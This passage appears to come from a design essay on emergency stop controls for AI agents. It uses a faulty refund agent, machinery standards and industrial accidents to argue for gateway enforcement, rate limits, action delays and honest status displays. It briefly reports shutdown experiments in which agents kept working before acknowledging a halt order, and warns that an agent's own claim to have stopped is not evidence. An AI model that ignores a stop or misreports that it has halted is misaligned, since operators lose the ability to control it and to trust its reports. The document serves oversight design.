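The same method works inside the software that runs the model. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026) describes a design in which an interruption raises the number and every request and output carries one, so the system can discard a reply that the model was still generating when the interruption came.

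For this to work, the gateway has to mark work with the current number when the run creates it. If a worker could ask for the number just before sending its refund, the old thread in step 4 would get 8 and its refund would go through. Raising the number also has no effect unless something checks it where the action leaves the system. In Zhu and Wang's own test suite, which simulated the outside services, a late action got through in both runs that relied on cancellation alone, and in the one run that raised the number without checking it at the exit. The system refused the late action in all four runs that raised the number and checked it at the exit, including one after a restart. Seven runs are very few, but they show the logic working as designed.

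The stop can also arrive after the gateway has checked a refund but before it sends it, so a refund approved under number 7 could go out after the number has become 8. Zhan and colleagues prevent this with a lock that only one process can hold at a time. Their gateway takes the lock, checks the action again, records it and then sends it. A stop command needs the same lock, so each refund is either sent before the stop takes effect or checked after it.

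The number doesn't affect refunds that the payment service has already accepted, because that service has no record of the shop's numbers. So the agent should not be able to schedule payments directly with the service. If it schedules them in the shop's own software instead, each payment has to go back through the gateway when it is due.

The shop also has to decide how much work should share a number. A single number for all four refund sub-agents suits an operator in a hurry. If another agent uses some of the same worker programs to book deliveries, its jobs should have a separate number, so that the workers can keep booking deliveries while the gateway refuses their refunds. A number can't stop agents that someone starts with new permission after the stop, as happened at OpenAI, so the stop also has to block new runs until a person resets it.

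### When the gate itself fails

A gate is one more part of the shop's system that can break. A tool that can't reach the gate should do nothing, since otherwise a network failure would disable the stop. Khan tested this by never starting the gate, and then by killing it in the middle of a session, and the tool did not act in either case. After a restart, the gate reloaded its saved record and still blocked actions from cancelled runs. If part of the record is unreadable, SoundGate will not start until somebody repairs the record, because the unreadable part might contain a cancellation. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a different system with the same policy, where an outage of the central register suspends all new tool calls.

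While the gate is down, the shop pays no refunds. An agent whose work can't wait needs a fallback that works without the gate. Running spare copies of the gate shortens the interruption. In a single trial on one machine, Khan killed the leading copy of three, and another took over within 1.9 seconds and still blocked a repeat of an action that the first had released.

If the operator presses stop while the gate is down, the stop seems to have worked because nothing can leave. But the gate then restarts with the old number and lets the faulty run continue. The button should keep sending its command until the gate has saved it. It would be safer if the gate also started closed after any crash and waited for a person to open it, although each crash would then cause a needless stop.

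A gate can also be running but too slow. The system built by Zhan and colleagues traces which agents have read faulty output and stops only those, which preserves more healthy work than stopping every agent. It contained every fault in their main tests. But when they ran 63 agents at once, the central program fell tens of seconds behind in reading the agents' records. In 21 of 22 runs, at least one faulty action took effect after the alarm, although the program never wrongly reported that it had contained a fault. A cruder method is better for an emergency stop, because the gateway only compares two numbers and needs no information from elsewhere. Tracing can come afterwards, when people are deciding what to restart.

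The gate may also contain bugs. During development, Khan's random tests found that submitting a held action a second time could release it twice. A gate should be small enough to test this thoroughly, which is another reason to leave out clever features.

### Estimating the damage

A designer can combine these delays into a rough estimate of what a fault will cost before it stops:

**effects after onset = rate × (notice + decide + reach + propagate) + calls in flight**

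*Rate* is the number of harmful actions per second. *Notice* is the time from the start of the fault until somebody sees it, *decide* is the time until that person chooses to stop the agent, and *reach* is the time to get to the control and press it. *Propagate* is the time until the stop takes effect everywhere. *Calls in flight* are actions the agent has already sent, which will finish despite the stop.

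The faulty refund agent makes 0.5 refunds a second and has up to four in flight. Suppose the operator notices after 20 seconds, decides in 5, reaches the control in 10, and the stop takes 2 seconds to spread. The agent makes 18.5 refunds in those 37 seconds. If four more are in flight and go through, the shop loses about 22 refunds, or 900 dollars.

Suppose the operator has to find a laptop, sign in and look for the right page, and reaching the control takes 90 seconds. The total time rises to 117 seconds, long enough for about 62 refunds, or 2,500 dollars.

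Every second of delay costs 20 dollars, wherever it occurs, so the designer should look for the seconds that are cheapest to remove. The next table starts from the slower case and treats each change separately.

| Change | Time saved | Saved in each incident |
|---|---|---|
| Put the control on the operator's phone and on every page they use, so that reaching it takes 10 seconds instead of 90 | 80 seconds | $1,600 |
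| Sound an alarm when a refund doesn't match an order, so that noticing takes 5 seconds instead of 20 | 15 seconds | $300 |
| Tell staff to press without asking anyone, so that deciding takes 2 seconds instead of 5 | 3 seconds | $60 |
| Send the stop over a faster connection, so that it spreads in half a second instead of 2 | 1.5 seconds | $30 |

Moving the control is the best choice because it saves more time than the other three changes together and may take a developer a day or two. Once the operator can reach the control in 10 seconds, noticing the problem becomes the longest delay, so the alarm is the next thing to build.

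Twenty seconds is also an optimistic estimate of how long it takes someone to notice a fault. Riders passed the man on the Davis station escalator for more than twenty minutes. If the refund fault went unnoticed for that long, the shop would lose about $24,500, and the position of the button would hardly affect the loss.

Making the stop spread faster saves the least, provided that it reaches everything. Zhan and colleagues found that a command to their busiest site took at most 2.3 seconds in 99 percent of cases, and a delay of that length would lose the shop 46 dollars. But if the stop misses one of the four sub-agents and nobody notices for ten minutes, the shop loses another 3,000 dollars. A developer with a week to spend on this part of the system should use it to find work that the stop doesn't reach, rather than to make the stop faster.

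### Slowing the agent down

A faster stop shortens the time a fault has to do damage, and a rate limit also reduces the money lost in each second of that time. Suppose a different fault makes the agent pay 300 refunds a minute instead of 30. In the 37 seconds of the faster case, it would pay about 189 refunds, or 7,560 dollars. If the gateway releases no more than 30 a minute, the loss is 900 dollars again. To keep the loss that low without the limit, the operator would have to notice the fault, decide to stop the agent, press the control and have the stop take effect within 3.7 seconds, which hardly anyone could manage.

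The limit must allow legitimate work, so it helps most when an agent can act much faster than anyone needs. Nobody needed Summer Yue's inbox cleared in minutes, for example. The shop may also need fewer refunds at night. If three a minute are enough then, that limit would reduce the loss in the 117-second case from $2,500 to about $400, including $160 for the four refunds in flight.

The other possibility is to delay each action before it becomes final. Some email services do this so that users can undo a message for a few seconds after pressing send. The shop's gateway could hold each refund for 60 seconds before passing it to the payment service. An operator who stops the agent within 37 seconds then loses nothing, because the gateway still holds even the first wrong refund. After the stop, the waiting refunds carry an old generation number, so the gateway rejects them when their 60 seconds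 end.

| Delay before each refund leaves | Loss if the stop takes hold after 37 seconds | Loss if it takes hold after 117 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | $900 | $2,500 |
| 60 seconds | $0 | $1,300 |
| 2 minutes | $0 | $0 |

A two-minute delay matters little to customers, who often wait days for a refund to appear on their card. For this agent, the delay helps more than any improvement to the stop control would, and it takes little work to build. It also makes up for a badly placed button by giving people time to find it.

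Other agents can't delay their actions. A share order sent two minutes late may go out at the wrong price, and a robot arm has to move when the part arrives. Knight Capital's router could not have held back each trade, but a limit on the value of the shares it could build up would have reduced the loss without anyone having to find the cause first.

Neither method helps much when a fault sends refunds of ordinary size at the ordinary rate and nobody notices. The delay runs out, and the payments stay under the limit. To catch such a fault, the gateway would have to compare each refund with what the customer was owed before releasing it.

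## Designing the control itself

Putting the stop on the operator's phone and on every page they use saved the shop more money than any other change to the stop. The control also has to work on the first press, for someone who may never have used it. ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard for machinery, deals with this in detail. Its current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), does not cover software agents, but most of its requirements concern the person pressing the button and apply well to agents too.

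One clause requires that a decision to press the button "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". An operator who wonders what else the button might switch off will hesitate, so the designer has to work out those effects beforehand.

### What the machinery standard requires

A single human action must trigger the stop. On a screen, that means one click on a button that is already visible. Typing "stop" and sending it takes five keystrokes even when the text box is already selected, so a chat window needs a stop button too.

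The stop must override everything else the machine is doing, in every mode. An agent's stop therefore has to work while a permission dialog is open, a tool call is running or a hundred messages are queued. Under the standard, other safety functions, such as releasing trapped people or putting out a fire, must keep working after a stop. For the refund agent, these include the log and the alarm that compares refunds with orders. If the stop switched them off, the shop would have no record of the refunds still being processed.

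The stop must also be available at all times, which is harder in software. Control Design's *What are the different acceptable types of e-stop devices?* explains that a touchscreen cannot serve as a machine's emergency stop. Pressing an emergency stop has to force an electrical contact open, which a touchscreen can't do. The screen may also lose power, or somebody may reprogram it. By that standard, a button in an app or on a web page doesn't qualify either.

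Most agents will have to rely on such buttons, because their operators may be anywhere. But the shop can add a physical button in the office and wire it so that the program renews the agent's permission only while current flows through the button. Pressing the button or cutting its wire stops the current, so the refunds end when the permission runs out, even if every screen has frozen.

An emergency stop is latching, meaning it holds the machine stopped until someone deliberately resets it. A second press must therefore never restart the agent, because frightened people press repeatedly. This rules out a toggle button. Many chat products swap the send button for a stop button in the same place, so a double click could stop the agent and then send it a half-written message.

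ISO 13850 requires a red button, on a yellow background where practicable, and advises against any text or symbols. *ISO13850*, a guide by IDEC, which makes emergency stop buttons, explains why. Workers who can't read a label may hesitate over it, and even those who can read it probably recognise the colours faster. The arrows that show how to release the button should also be inconspicuous, since some people may think they show which way to press.

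On a screen, red already marks error messages, delete buttons and unread-message counts, so colour alone is a weak signal. An on-screen stop button should probably depart from the standard and carry the word "Stop" in the operator's language, which screen readers can also announce to blind operators. The shop should reserve red on yellow for the stop button.

The table lists an equivalent of each requirement for the places where people usually control an agent. The last row covers controls that have lost their connection.

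| Requirement | Screen | Keyboard | Phone | Chat window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single action | One click on a button that is always visible | One key combination that works in every mode | One press, without unlocking the phone | A button near the text box |
| Priority | Works with a dialog open | Reaches the harness during a tool call | Uses a separate channel from chat messages | Bypasses the message queue |
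| Availability | Appears on every page, with a physical button as backup | Works whichever window is active | Has the physical button as backup for a flat battery | Stays in the same place when the agent is idle |
| Latching | Another click only repeats the stop | Another press never resumes the work | Every phone shows the same stopped state | New messages do not restart the agent |
| Colour and marking | Red on yellow, with the word "Stop" | A red key on a yellow surround | The same as on the screen | Looks different from the send button and sits apart from it |
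| Dead controls | Button changes when the connection fails | Terminal shows a warning | App shows another way to stop the agent | Button changes, even if old messages remain visible |

### A stop button that looks live

Some machines have an emergency stop on a portable control panel. When someone unplugs the panel, the red button may look the same but do nothing. Hoist Magazine describes this problem with wireless controllers. A person who sees an emergency developing may find a controller lying beside a machine, and without training they can't tell whether it is active or which machine it controls. They might waste time pressing an inactive button.

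For machines with such panels, ISO 13850 therefore requires at least one emergency stop that is permanently available, for example in a fixed position on the machine. The manufacturer must also help people tell active buttons from inactive ones by lighting the active button, covering the inactive one or providing proper storage for panels not in use.

*Use of illumination to differentiate between active and inactive emergency stop devices* (2019), a position paper from the German occupational safety institute IFA, considers two ways a stop's light can be wrong. If the light is on but the stop is dead, the operator presses it and nothing happens. If the light is off but the stop works, the operator may not try it, which European guidance treats as the lesser hazard. On a portable panel, IFA expects monitoring for the first fault to meet the same standard as the stop function itself, and accepts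 a slightly lower standard for the second. Detecting either fault should trigger the emergency stop.

A phone that has lost its signal may still show a bright red stop button. The app should check every few seconds that the gateway can receive a stop. If it gets no answer, it should change the button's appearance and show another way to stop the agent, such as the telephone number of the office with the physical button. The changed button should still accept a press, because the display may be wrong.

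Applying IFA's rule in full would halt the refunds whenever an operator's phone lost signal, such as in a train tunnel. The shop could apply the rule only to the physical button and treat the phones as extra controls.

### The button that drivers had to hold

On 28 August 2009, a Lexus ES 350 failed to stop at the end of Highway 125 near San Diego, and four people died. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* (2011), the car was travelling at very high speed, and the wrong type of floor mat had apparently trapped the accelerator pedal. The driver had served 19 years in the California Highway Patrol but was driving a loaned car.

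The car had a push button instead of an ignition key. A push turned off the engine at once if the car was stationary, but if it was moving, the driver had to hold the button for up to three seconds. Nothing on the dashboard indicated this.

The investigator listed the button among the crash's significant factors, but that does not establish that the driver tried it and let go too soon. A crash in California two years earlier provides better evidence. A Toyota Camry accelerated unexpectedly and hit another car, killing the other driver. The Camry's driver reported pushing the power button several times and did not know about the three-second hold.

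Manufacturers required drivers to hold the button down because a driver who bumped it at speed could otherwise lose the engine without warning. But NASA engineers who studied the problem for NHTSA pointed out that people in an emergency go back to what has always worked. These drivers were used to pushing the button briefly, which would not turn off the engine at speed no matter how many times they did it.

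In 2011, NHTSA proposed that drivers should hold the button for half a second to stop the engine, whether the car was moving or parked. The engine would then have to shut off within about a second. Half a second was the shortest hold in a voluntary guideline from the Society of Automotive Engineers, which allowed up to two seconds in a moving car. The guideline also had the engine stop after two or three presses in a row. NHTSA left this out because it expected that drivers who used the same movement every day would not need repeated presses.

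Some manufacturers had the car shift into neutral instead, which kept the power steering and brakes working. NHTSA did not want to allow this because it thought drivers who press "off" expect the engine to turn off and might be confused if it kept running.

The proposal relied on drivers' complaints, most of which nobody had investigated. NHTSA asked the public for data on whether accidental shut-offs were more dangerous than failed ones. NHTSA's *Rulemaking Status Report* (2024) still listed the rule as unfinished 13 years later, with a supplementary proposal planned for summer 2025.

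The engineers' provision for repeated presses is worth keeping for an agent. A stop button clicked with a mouse needs no hold. A phone in a pocket can register stray touches, so a half-second hold makes sense there and costs the shop only 10 dollars in wrong refunds. The app should also accept several quick taps, because a frightened person is likely to tap that way.

### Hidden conditions in agent products

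Several agent products also have stop controls that work only in some situations. The table compares four of them with the car.

| Product | What someone in a hurry might do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lexus ES 350, moving | Push the button briefly several times | The engine keeps running |
| Copilot CLI, with prompts queued | Press Esc twice | The latest queued prompt disappears and the work continues |
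| Claude Code, with sub-agents in the background | Press Ctrl+C | The current generation ends and the sub-agents continue |
| OpenClaw | Type "stop deleting my email" | The software treats it as an ordinary message |
| Antigravity, according to one user | Type "please stop previous process" | The message waits while the command keeps running |

Antigravity is Google's coding tool. On Google's developer forum, Ihza_Fikri_Zaki_Karu, in *[Antigravity IDE / Agent Execution] Unable to cancel/interrupt ongoing agent execution* reported that there was no working stop button while the agent ran a command. Typing a request to stop produced only a notice that the program had not yet processed the previous input. Someone replied that manual interrupts were "failing to propagate" and advised restarting the whole application. If the agent remained stuck, the user could wait for a 30-second time limit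 to expire, which is long enough for the faulty refund agent to pay out 600 dollars.

One complaint does not show how common the problem is, and a later version may have fixed it. But if the report is accurate, the stop request had to wait for the work it was meant to end. Summer Yue's messages to OpenClaw may have been held up the same way.

Most of these conditions, like the three-second hold, have an ordinary purpose. Programmers want Esc to remove a queued prompt without ending an hour's work. Developers can keep that behaviour and still help someone in a panic by making repeated presses do more. For example, the first Ctrl+C might cancel the current generation, and three within two seconds might also stop every sub-agent.

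Typed orders are harder to handle. While the agent is acting, the harness could treat any message containing "stop" as an emergency stop. That would catch "stop deleting my email", but it would also halt the agent when its owner writes "don't stop until you've finished". Whether this is acceptable depends on how much trouble a needless stop causes.

### One stop button or several controls

TechTarget advises companies to give their agents several kinds of stop and to use the mildest one that fits the fault. The emergency stop, which halts the entire system, is a last resort, and a small drift in an agent's data does not justify using it. A pause can suspend one troubled session while the others continue, so more customers are still served.

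An operator faced with pause, redirect, cancel and stop has to choose among four options. The pilots at Kegworth and in Taiwan had only two engines to choose between, and they chose the wrong one. One of TechTarget's examples is a support agent that issues refunds outside the company's policy. TechTarget suggests disabling the agent, revoking its access to tools and halting its current sessions. An operator could get the same result by pressing one button, without knowing the cause.

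The shop can put pause and cancel beside each task and one large stop button elsewhere on the page, if choosing the wrong control does little harm. If pause and cancel also make the gateway immediately refuse new refunds from that task, an operator who presses either one in an emergency at least keeps more money from leaving through that task, and can press stop afterwards. Redirection can't work this way because the agent has to keep running to receive the new instruction, so its control should not look like one that halts anything.

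### Stopping one agent or all of them

In ISO 13850, the part of the machinery that a button stops is its span of control, which by default is the whole machine. A manufacturer may divide the machinery into smaller spans if stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. The operator must then be able to tell at each button what it stops. Pressing one button must not prevent another from working.

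The standard also tells designers to consider what people can see from the button and whether they can recognise the danger. An operator may well see what a misbehaving program is doing, such as paying out money or sending emails, but can't see which program it is, so it makes sense to divide an agent system by its effects. One button could stop all payments, whichever agent requests them, and another could stop all outgoing messages. This is possible because every request passes through the gateway.

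This arrangement will sometimes interrupt agents that are working correctly. If a second agent cancels and refunds orders, pressing the payments button will leave some customers with a cancelled order and no refund until payments restart. The shop can refund them later, but it may never recover money sent to the wrong people.

A button that stops every agent in the company is still worth having for when nobody can tell what is going on. It should not be the only stop button, because operators have more reason to hesitate if they know it will also interrupt deliveries and customer service.

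### Needless stops and confirmation

Many data centres have an emergency button near the exit that cuts the power to the whole room, partly to protect firefighters from electric shock. Staff and visitors have pressed these buttons by accident, sometimes because they mistook one for the button that opens the door. Every server goes off at once, and restarting them can take hours. Owners have responded by covering the buttons, and some leave them out where the electrical code allows it.

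A cover on a stop button has the same function as an "Are you sure?" message. Under ISO 13850, the preferred way to prevent accidental presses is to place the button away from heavy traffic. A protective surround is allowed only when it is necessary and other measures are not practicable. According to IDEC, machines such as machine tools could not have a surround until the 2015 revision.

For the refund agent, a confirmation message that takes three seconds to read and answer would cost 60 dollars in each real emergency. It could cost far more if the operator clicked once and looked away, believing that the agent had stopped. People also often learn to click "yes" without reading such messages, which then protect them less over time. Moving the stop control away from the buttons that staff use all day would prevent many accidental clicks without delaying anyone.

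Asking for confirmation is reasonable when a needless stop would do serious damage. At the shop, switching off the whole machine would also take down the website, so the stop button can carry out its other steps immediately and ask the operator to confirm only that one.

### Who may press the button

Another way to avoid needless stops is to tell few people about the control. The Washington Metro at one time did not advertise the stop buttons on its escalators. That may have prevented some pranks, but a rider caught in the steps who didn't know about the button would have had to wait for staff.

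Anyone may usually press the emergency stop on an escalator, so escalators occasionally stop without cause. The law is less clear for AI systems. Perez observes that the EU AI Act leaves open who may use the stop and when.

At the shop, the first person to notice wrong refunds may be a clerk answering puzzled customers. If the clerk needs two minutes to find a supervisor who can stop the agent, the delay costs 2,400 dollars. Every employee who deals with the agent's work should therefore be able to stop the agent.

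Customers should have a quick way to report a problem to staff, who can press the button, instead of a stop button of their own. A person who presses an escalator's button has to stand next to it, usually in view of other people, but anyone in the world could press a button on the shop's website, including a competitor who wanted to halt the refunds every morning.

Employees should not have to sign in during an emergency. Their phones can stay signed in with a credential that can stop the agent and do nothing else. If someone steals a phone, the shop risks a needless stop but not its customers' money. The shop can still let only a few people restart the agent.

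### How sure an operator should be

An operator who suspects that the refund agent has gone wrong can press stop now or spend 45 seconds checking. If the fault is real, checking first costs 900 dollars in wrong refunds. If nothing is wrong, pressing stop interrupts the agent needlessly.

Let *p* be the probability that the trouble is real, *C* the cost of a needless stop and *H* the harm that a needed stop averts, here 900 dollars. Pressing at once costs (1 − *p*) × *C* on average, and checking first costs *p* × *H*. Pressing is therefore the better choice when

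***p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)**

The answer depends heavily on what else the button does.

| What a needless press causes | *C* | Press if the probability of real trouble is above |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds wait a few minutes | $50 | 5% |
| Refunds wait while an engineer inspects the agent for half a day | $900 | 50% |
| The website goes down as well | $5,000 | 85% |

An operator with the cheapest of these stops should press it on a slight suspicion, while one with the most expensive should wait until nearly certain. Suppose the operator initially sees a 1 percent chance of a fault, then examines one refund every ten seconds. Each one looks odd, and odd refunds are three times as common when the agent is faulty. After two refunds, the probability of a fault is about 8 percent, which is enough to press the 50-dollar stop. It takes six to pass 85 percent and justify pressing the 5,000-dollar stop.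 The operator with that stop therefore presses 40 seconds later, by which time a faulty agent has paid out another 800 dollars.

When a stop is cheap, operators also press it needlessly more often, and the shop has to accept that. At the 5 percent threshold, the operator makes about 18 needless stops for each needed one. Together these cost 900 dollars, as much as the needed stop saves. A manager who counts only the false alarms may conclude that staff are too nervous, even though they are pressing at the right time.

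No one will work this out in an emergency, and the operator seldom knows how large the harm could become. If the fault would otherwise run for 45 minutes, as Knight Capital's did, *H* is 54,000 dollars, and even the 5,000-dollar stop is worth pressing once the probability of a fault reaches about 8 percent. The designer can do the calculation beforehand and give staff a simple rule, such as to press whenever they think there is at least a one-in-ten chance of a fault.

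That rule will fail if staff have their own reasons to wait. An employee who expects a reprimand for a false alarm will want more evidence before pressing. The shop can ease that worry by thanking staff even for needless stops, and it loses less from each one if the agent is quick to restart.

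## Showing what has and has not stopped

An employee who has just pressed stop will look at the screen to see whether it worked. If the screen wrongly shows that the refund agent has halted, they will probably turn to something else while the agent keeps paying refunds. If it shows nothing, they may press again or try something riskier. State feedback, which is what a system shows about its actual condition, has to prevent both outcomes. In 1979, a misleading light helped deceive the operators of a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for more than two hours. On two London trains, passengers who had raised the alarm saw almost nothing happen and climbed out.

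### The valve light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened as designed to let out steam, and the reactor then shut itself down. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, once the pressure had fallen, but it stuck open. A light in the control room showed that the electric power used to open the valve had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

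It stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, the cooling system lost about 32,000 gallons of water, over a third of its capacity. Emergency pumps had started automatically after two minutes. But the operators saw the water level rising in a tank connected to the reactor and thought the system was too full, so they cut the flow from about 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. In fact, steam forming in the reactor was pushing water up into the tank. Much of the core boiled dry, and the casings of around 90 percent of the fuel rods failed. Little radiation reached the public, but estimates of the cost ranged from $1 billion to $1.86 billion.

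The light was one cause, and the crew's interpretation of the drain pipe's temperature was another. The pipe, which led from the valve, reached 285°F, and one of the plant's procedures treated 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But the pipe was usually hot because a valve had been leaking, and the shift supervisor thought the extra heat was left over from the valve's brief opening, a sensible explanation for someone who believed the valve had closed. At 6:22 a.m. the operators shut a backup valve, which ended the leak. One of them testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it and that the crew could think of nothing else to try.

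Engineers had added the light to show if the valve stuck open, as it had a year earlier, but they connected it to the command sent to the valve instead of its actual position. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island incident summary* concludes that a "command to close" signal "is not an adequate proxy" for the valve's position.

After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission called on plants to show the position of these valves in the control room, according to its *Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves*. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, evaluated sensors that are fixed to the outside of a valve or a nearby pipe and detect the noise of steam rushing through. Steam flow is much louder than the background noise of a tightly shut valve.

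The shop has an equivalent of each of these three measurements. The command corresponds to the press of the stop button, the valve's position to whether the sub-agents are still running, and the steam to the money leaving through the payment service. The button press is the easiest to display because the app already has it, but it gives the operator no new information.

### Unanswered alarms on two London trains

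On 25 August 2013, smoke from a faulty motor entered a crowded Underground train at Holland Park station. As the train was leaving, a passenger pulled the emergency alarm, which stopped the train after about five metres, with the front of the first car in the tunnel. The doors stayed locked. *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes the evacuation that followed.

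The driver acknowledged the alarm and spoke over an intercom to the car he thought it had come from. Passengers shouted that there was a fire, but he heard "fight". He called his controller and walked back to investigate. People in the rest of the train heard no announcement, and one passenger feared that something had happened to the driver. About 100 seconds after the train stopped, people began climbing out through the gaps between the cars. Around 13 got out before the driver opened the doors, just under four minutes after the stop. They were at virtually no risk from fire, but they could have fallen onto the track.

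On 5 May 2023, smoke entered a train leaving Clapham Common. A passenger's alarm stopped it with two of its six cars in the tunnel. The driver tried two or three times to understand the passengers in one car but made no announcement to the whole train for about four and a half minutes. By then people had broken windows, and about 100 of the estimated 500 passengers had left through them or between the cars, according to RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024). A few passengers reported minor injuries.

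An employee on the platform had the same trouble as the passengers. The employee radioed the station manager five times, asking first for an evacuation and then for permission to open the doors, but heard no reply. The manager was closing the station gates in a noisy street and had caught only part of one message, while the employee at first assumed that the manager was busy speaking to the control room.

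In both incidents passengers used the alarm correctly and it worked as designed. It was designed that way because passengers are usually safest on the train, and emergencies are usually best dealt with at a station. Prompt announcements might not have kept everyone on board, because the smoke and locked doors also frightened people. But RAIB cites research on crowds suggesting that fear can keep spreading until someone in authority explains what is happening.

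These accidents suggest that an agent's stop control should acknowledge a press at once and then report the condition the system has measured. The acknowledgement must also be accurate. On the Holland Park train, a sign reading "driver aware" lit up under the alarm handle when the driver pressed a button in the cab. On the Clapham Common train, as RAIB describes it, the same sign lit up as soon as a passenger activated the alarm, and a second sign lit up when the driver answered. If that description is exact, the first sign had the same flaw as the light at Three Mile Island, because it showed only that the alarm had gone off.

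### Four conditions for the display

A display for the refund agent needs to distinguish four conditions. It should show one for each sub-agent and each payment in flight.

| Condition | What it means | Evidence needed | Where to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop requested | Somebody has pressed the button, and the command is on its way | The device registered the press | The operator's phone or computer |
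| Stop received | The part that must enforce the stop has the command | A receipt for this particular press, sent after saving the stop | The gateway, and the machine running each sub-agent |
| Effects confirmed ended | Nothing more can happen from this source | The operating system reports that the sub-agent's container has gone; the payment service gives a final result for each refund | The operating system and the payment service |
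| Unknown | The evidence is missing, contradictory or too old | None | The display applies this condition by default |

The gateway should send its receipt only after saving the stop to disk. If it sent the receipt first and then crashed, the operator would see "stop received" while the gateway restarted with no record of the stop.

When a sub-agent is silent, its status has to count as unknown, because it may have ended or it may have lost its connection and still be working. The employee at Clapham Common took the manager's silence as a good sign, and people will do the same with a blank screen. An opinion piece in Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard can suggest a problem has ended while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

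Old evidence can mislead too. At Three Mile Island, the printer that recorded alarms ran more than two hours behind events. The shop's display should therefore show the age of each reading and change a sub-agent's condition to "unknown" if no fresh evidence arrives for, say, two seconds. The phone has to do this with its own clock, because if it waited for a server to report "unknown", a broken connection would leave the last reassuring message on the screen.

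A container that has ended is an exception, because the operating system's report that it ended stays true. The only thing left to check is whether anything has restarted it.

The indication must also not appear for the wrong reason. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required plants to have an unambiguous indication that the core was getting too little cooling. It had to work whatever the cause, and nothing unrelated could set it off. The shop would break the second requirement if it treated a minute without refunds as proof of a stop, because customers may not be asking for any at three in the morning.

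The gateway's own count would miss a refund that reached the payment service by another route, such as an old script with its own password. The display should therefore retrieve a list of every refund the payment service has received from the shop since the stop button was pressed. If that list doesn't match the gateway's record, the display should show payments as unknown.

Separate lines for the agent and its payments let an operator see that all four sub-agents have ended while two refunds remain in doubt. A single light for everything would stay on "unknown" until the slowest payment had settled, which might take days, and staff would soon ignore it.

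### Why the agent's own report is not evidence

An agent may well reply "I have stopped all refunds," but the display should not change any condition it shows based on that message. In the shutdown experiments described earlier, 20 agents acknowledged an order to halt in their final message, after finishing most or all of the work.

An agent's report can be wrong even if its model is trying to follow the order. The model's context usually doesn't include the worker threads, the queue on another server or the jobs scheduled for midnight. A sub-agent may also have started something since the model last received an update on it. The model can check the payment service only by making another tool call, which the stop should already have blocked.

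A new message from an agent after an emergency stop is a bad sign, because a halted harness would not request another reply from the model. But the message may have been delayed on its way to the screen, so the display should compare the time it was written with the time of the stop. If the model wrote it after the stop, the display should warn the operator that part of the agent is still running.

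The agent's account may still help an engineer understand later what the agent was trying to do, as long as the engineer checks each claim against the gateway and payment service records.

### What the operator needs, and when

In the first second, the operator needs to know only that the system has received the stop. Robert Miller proposed in 1968 that a computer should respond to a key press within about 0.1 seconds. Jakob Nielsen's widely used 1993 guidelines give the same limit for a response that feels immediate, about one second for keeping a person's train of thought, and about ten seconds for keeping their attention. These are rules of thumb for ordinary computer use, and a frightened person is likely to be less patient.

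The phone can meet the first limit by itself, by vibrating and showing "stop requested". A receipt from the gateway should follow within a second. If it doesn't, the phone should show that the stop is unconfirmed, keep sending the command and display the office's telephone number. The receipt should feel different from the first vibration, so that an operator who is looking elsewhere can tell them apart.

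Other people who can see the problem should also see the receipt. At Holland Park the sign lit up only in the car where somebody had pulled the handle. If one clerk stops the refund agent, every employee who deals with refunds should see who stopped it and when. Otherwise they may assume nobody has acted.

In the first minute, the operator needs to know what is still running and whether anything is left to do. Three or four lines of text are enough to show this. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident at Three Mile Island, and one operator later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. Accurate information can also be hard to see. Two lights correctly showed that valves on the emergency water lines were closed, but a maintenance tag covered one and the operators missed the other for eight minutes.

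Announcements on stopped trains are a rough guide to how often the display should update. RAIB quotes London Underground guidance that drivers stopped between stations should explain the delay within 30 seconds and then speak at least every three minutes. An agent's display can update far more often. Even when nothing has changed, it should show that the system is still checking, for example by giving the time of the last attempt to reach a sub-agent that isn't responding.

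Afterwards, people need a complete list of the agent's effects, divided into three groups:

- **Completed:** the payment service has confirmed that the customer has the money.
- **Pending:** the service has accepted the refund but has not yet paid it.
- **Doubtful:** the gateway sent the refund and never received an answer.

To list doubtful refunds, the gateway has to record each refund before sending it and add the answer when it arrives. After a crash, an entry without an answer is a refund that may or may not have gone through. If the gateway recorded refunds only after receiving an answer, the doubtful ones would be missing from a list that looked complete.

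The list must also survive the stop. Killing a container can destroy the files inside it, so the gateway should keep the record on a machine that the agent can't reach. At Holland Park, somebody uncoupled the train's cars and erased a log that might have helped investigators explain part of the smoke. Investigators at Three Mile Island had readings that no rule required the plant to keep, because the reactor's supplier had installed a data recorder for the plant's start-up and never removed it. Rules for AI have a similar gap. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none with a complete account of what must be preserved after a stop.

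The app should send the stop command first and request the status afterwards, over a separate connection, so that a slow status display cannot delay the command. The status display should open beside the stop button without covering it.

### The refund agent after the press

Suppose the faulty agent has completed 18 wrong refunds when an operator presses stop, and each of its four sub-agents has one more in progress. Each sub-agent runs on its own rented server, and the fourth server has stopped responding to commands. The payment service is also slow to report on two of the refunds.

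| Time after the press | What happens | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | The phone registers the press and sends the command | "Stop requested", and the phone vibrates |
| 0.4 seconds | The gateway saves the stop and begins refusing refunds | "Stop received. The gateway is refusing new refunds." |
| 1 second | Servers 1, 2 and 3 acknowledge the stop | Sub-agents 1 to 3: stop received. Sub-agent 4: stop requested |
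| 3 seconds | The payment service reports one refund paid and another accepted for payment overnight. Server 4 is still silent | Payments: one completed, one pending, two unknown. Sub-agent 4: unknown |
| 5 seconds | The first three servers kill their containers and report them gone | Sub-agents 1 to 3: confirmed ended. Sub-agent 4: unknown |
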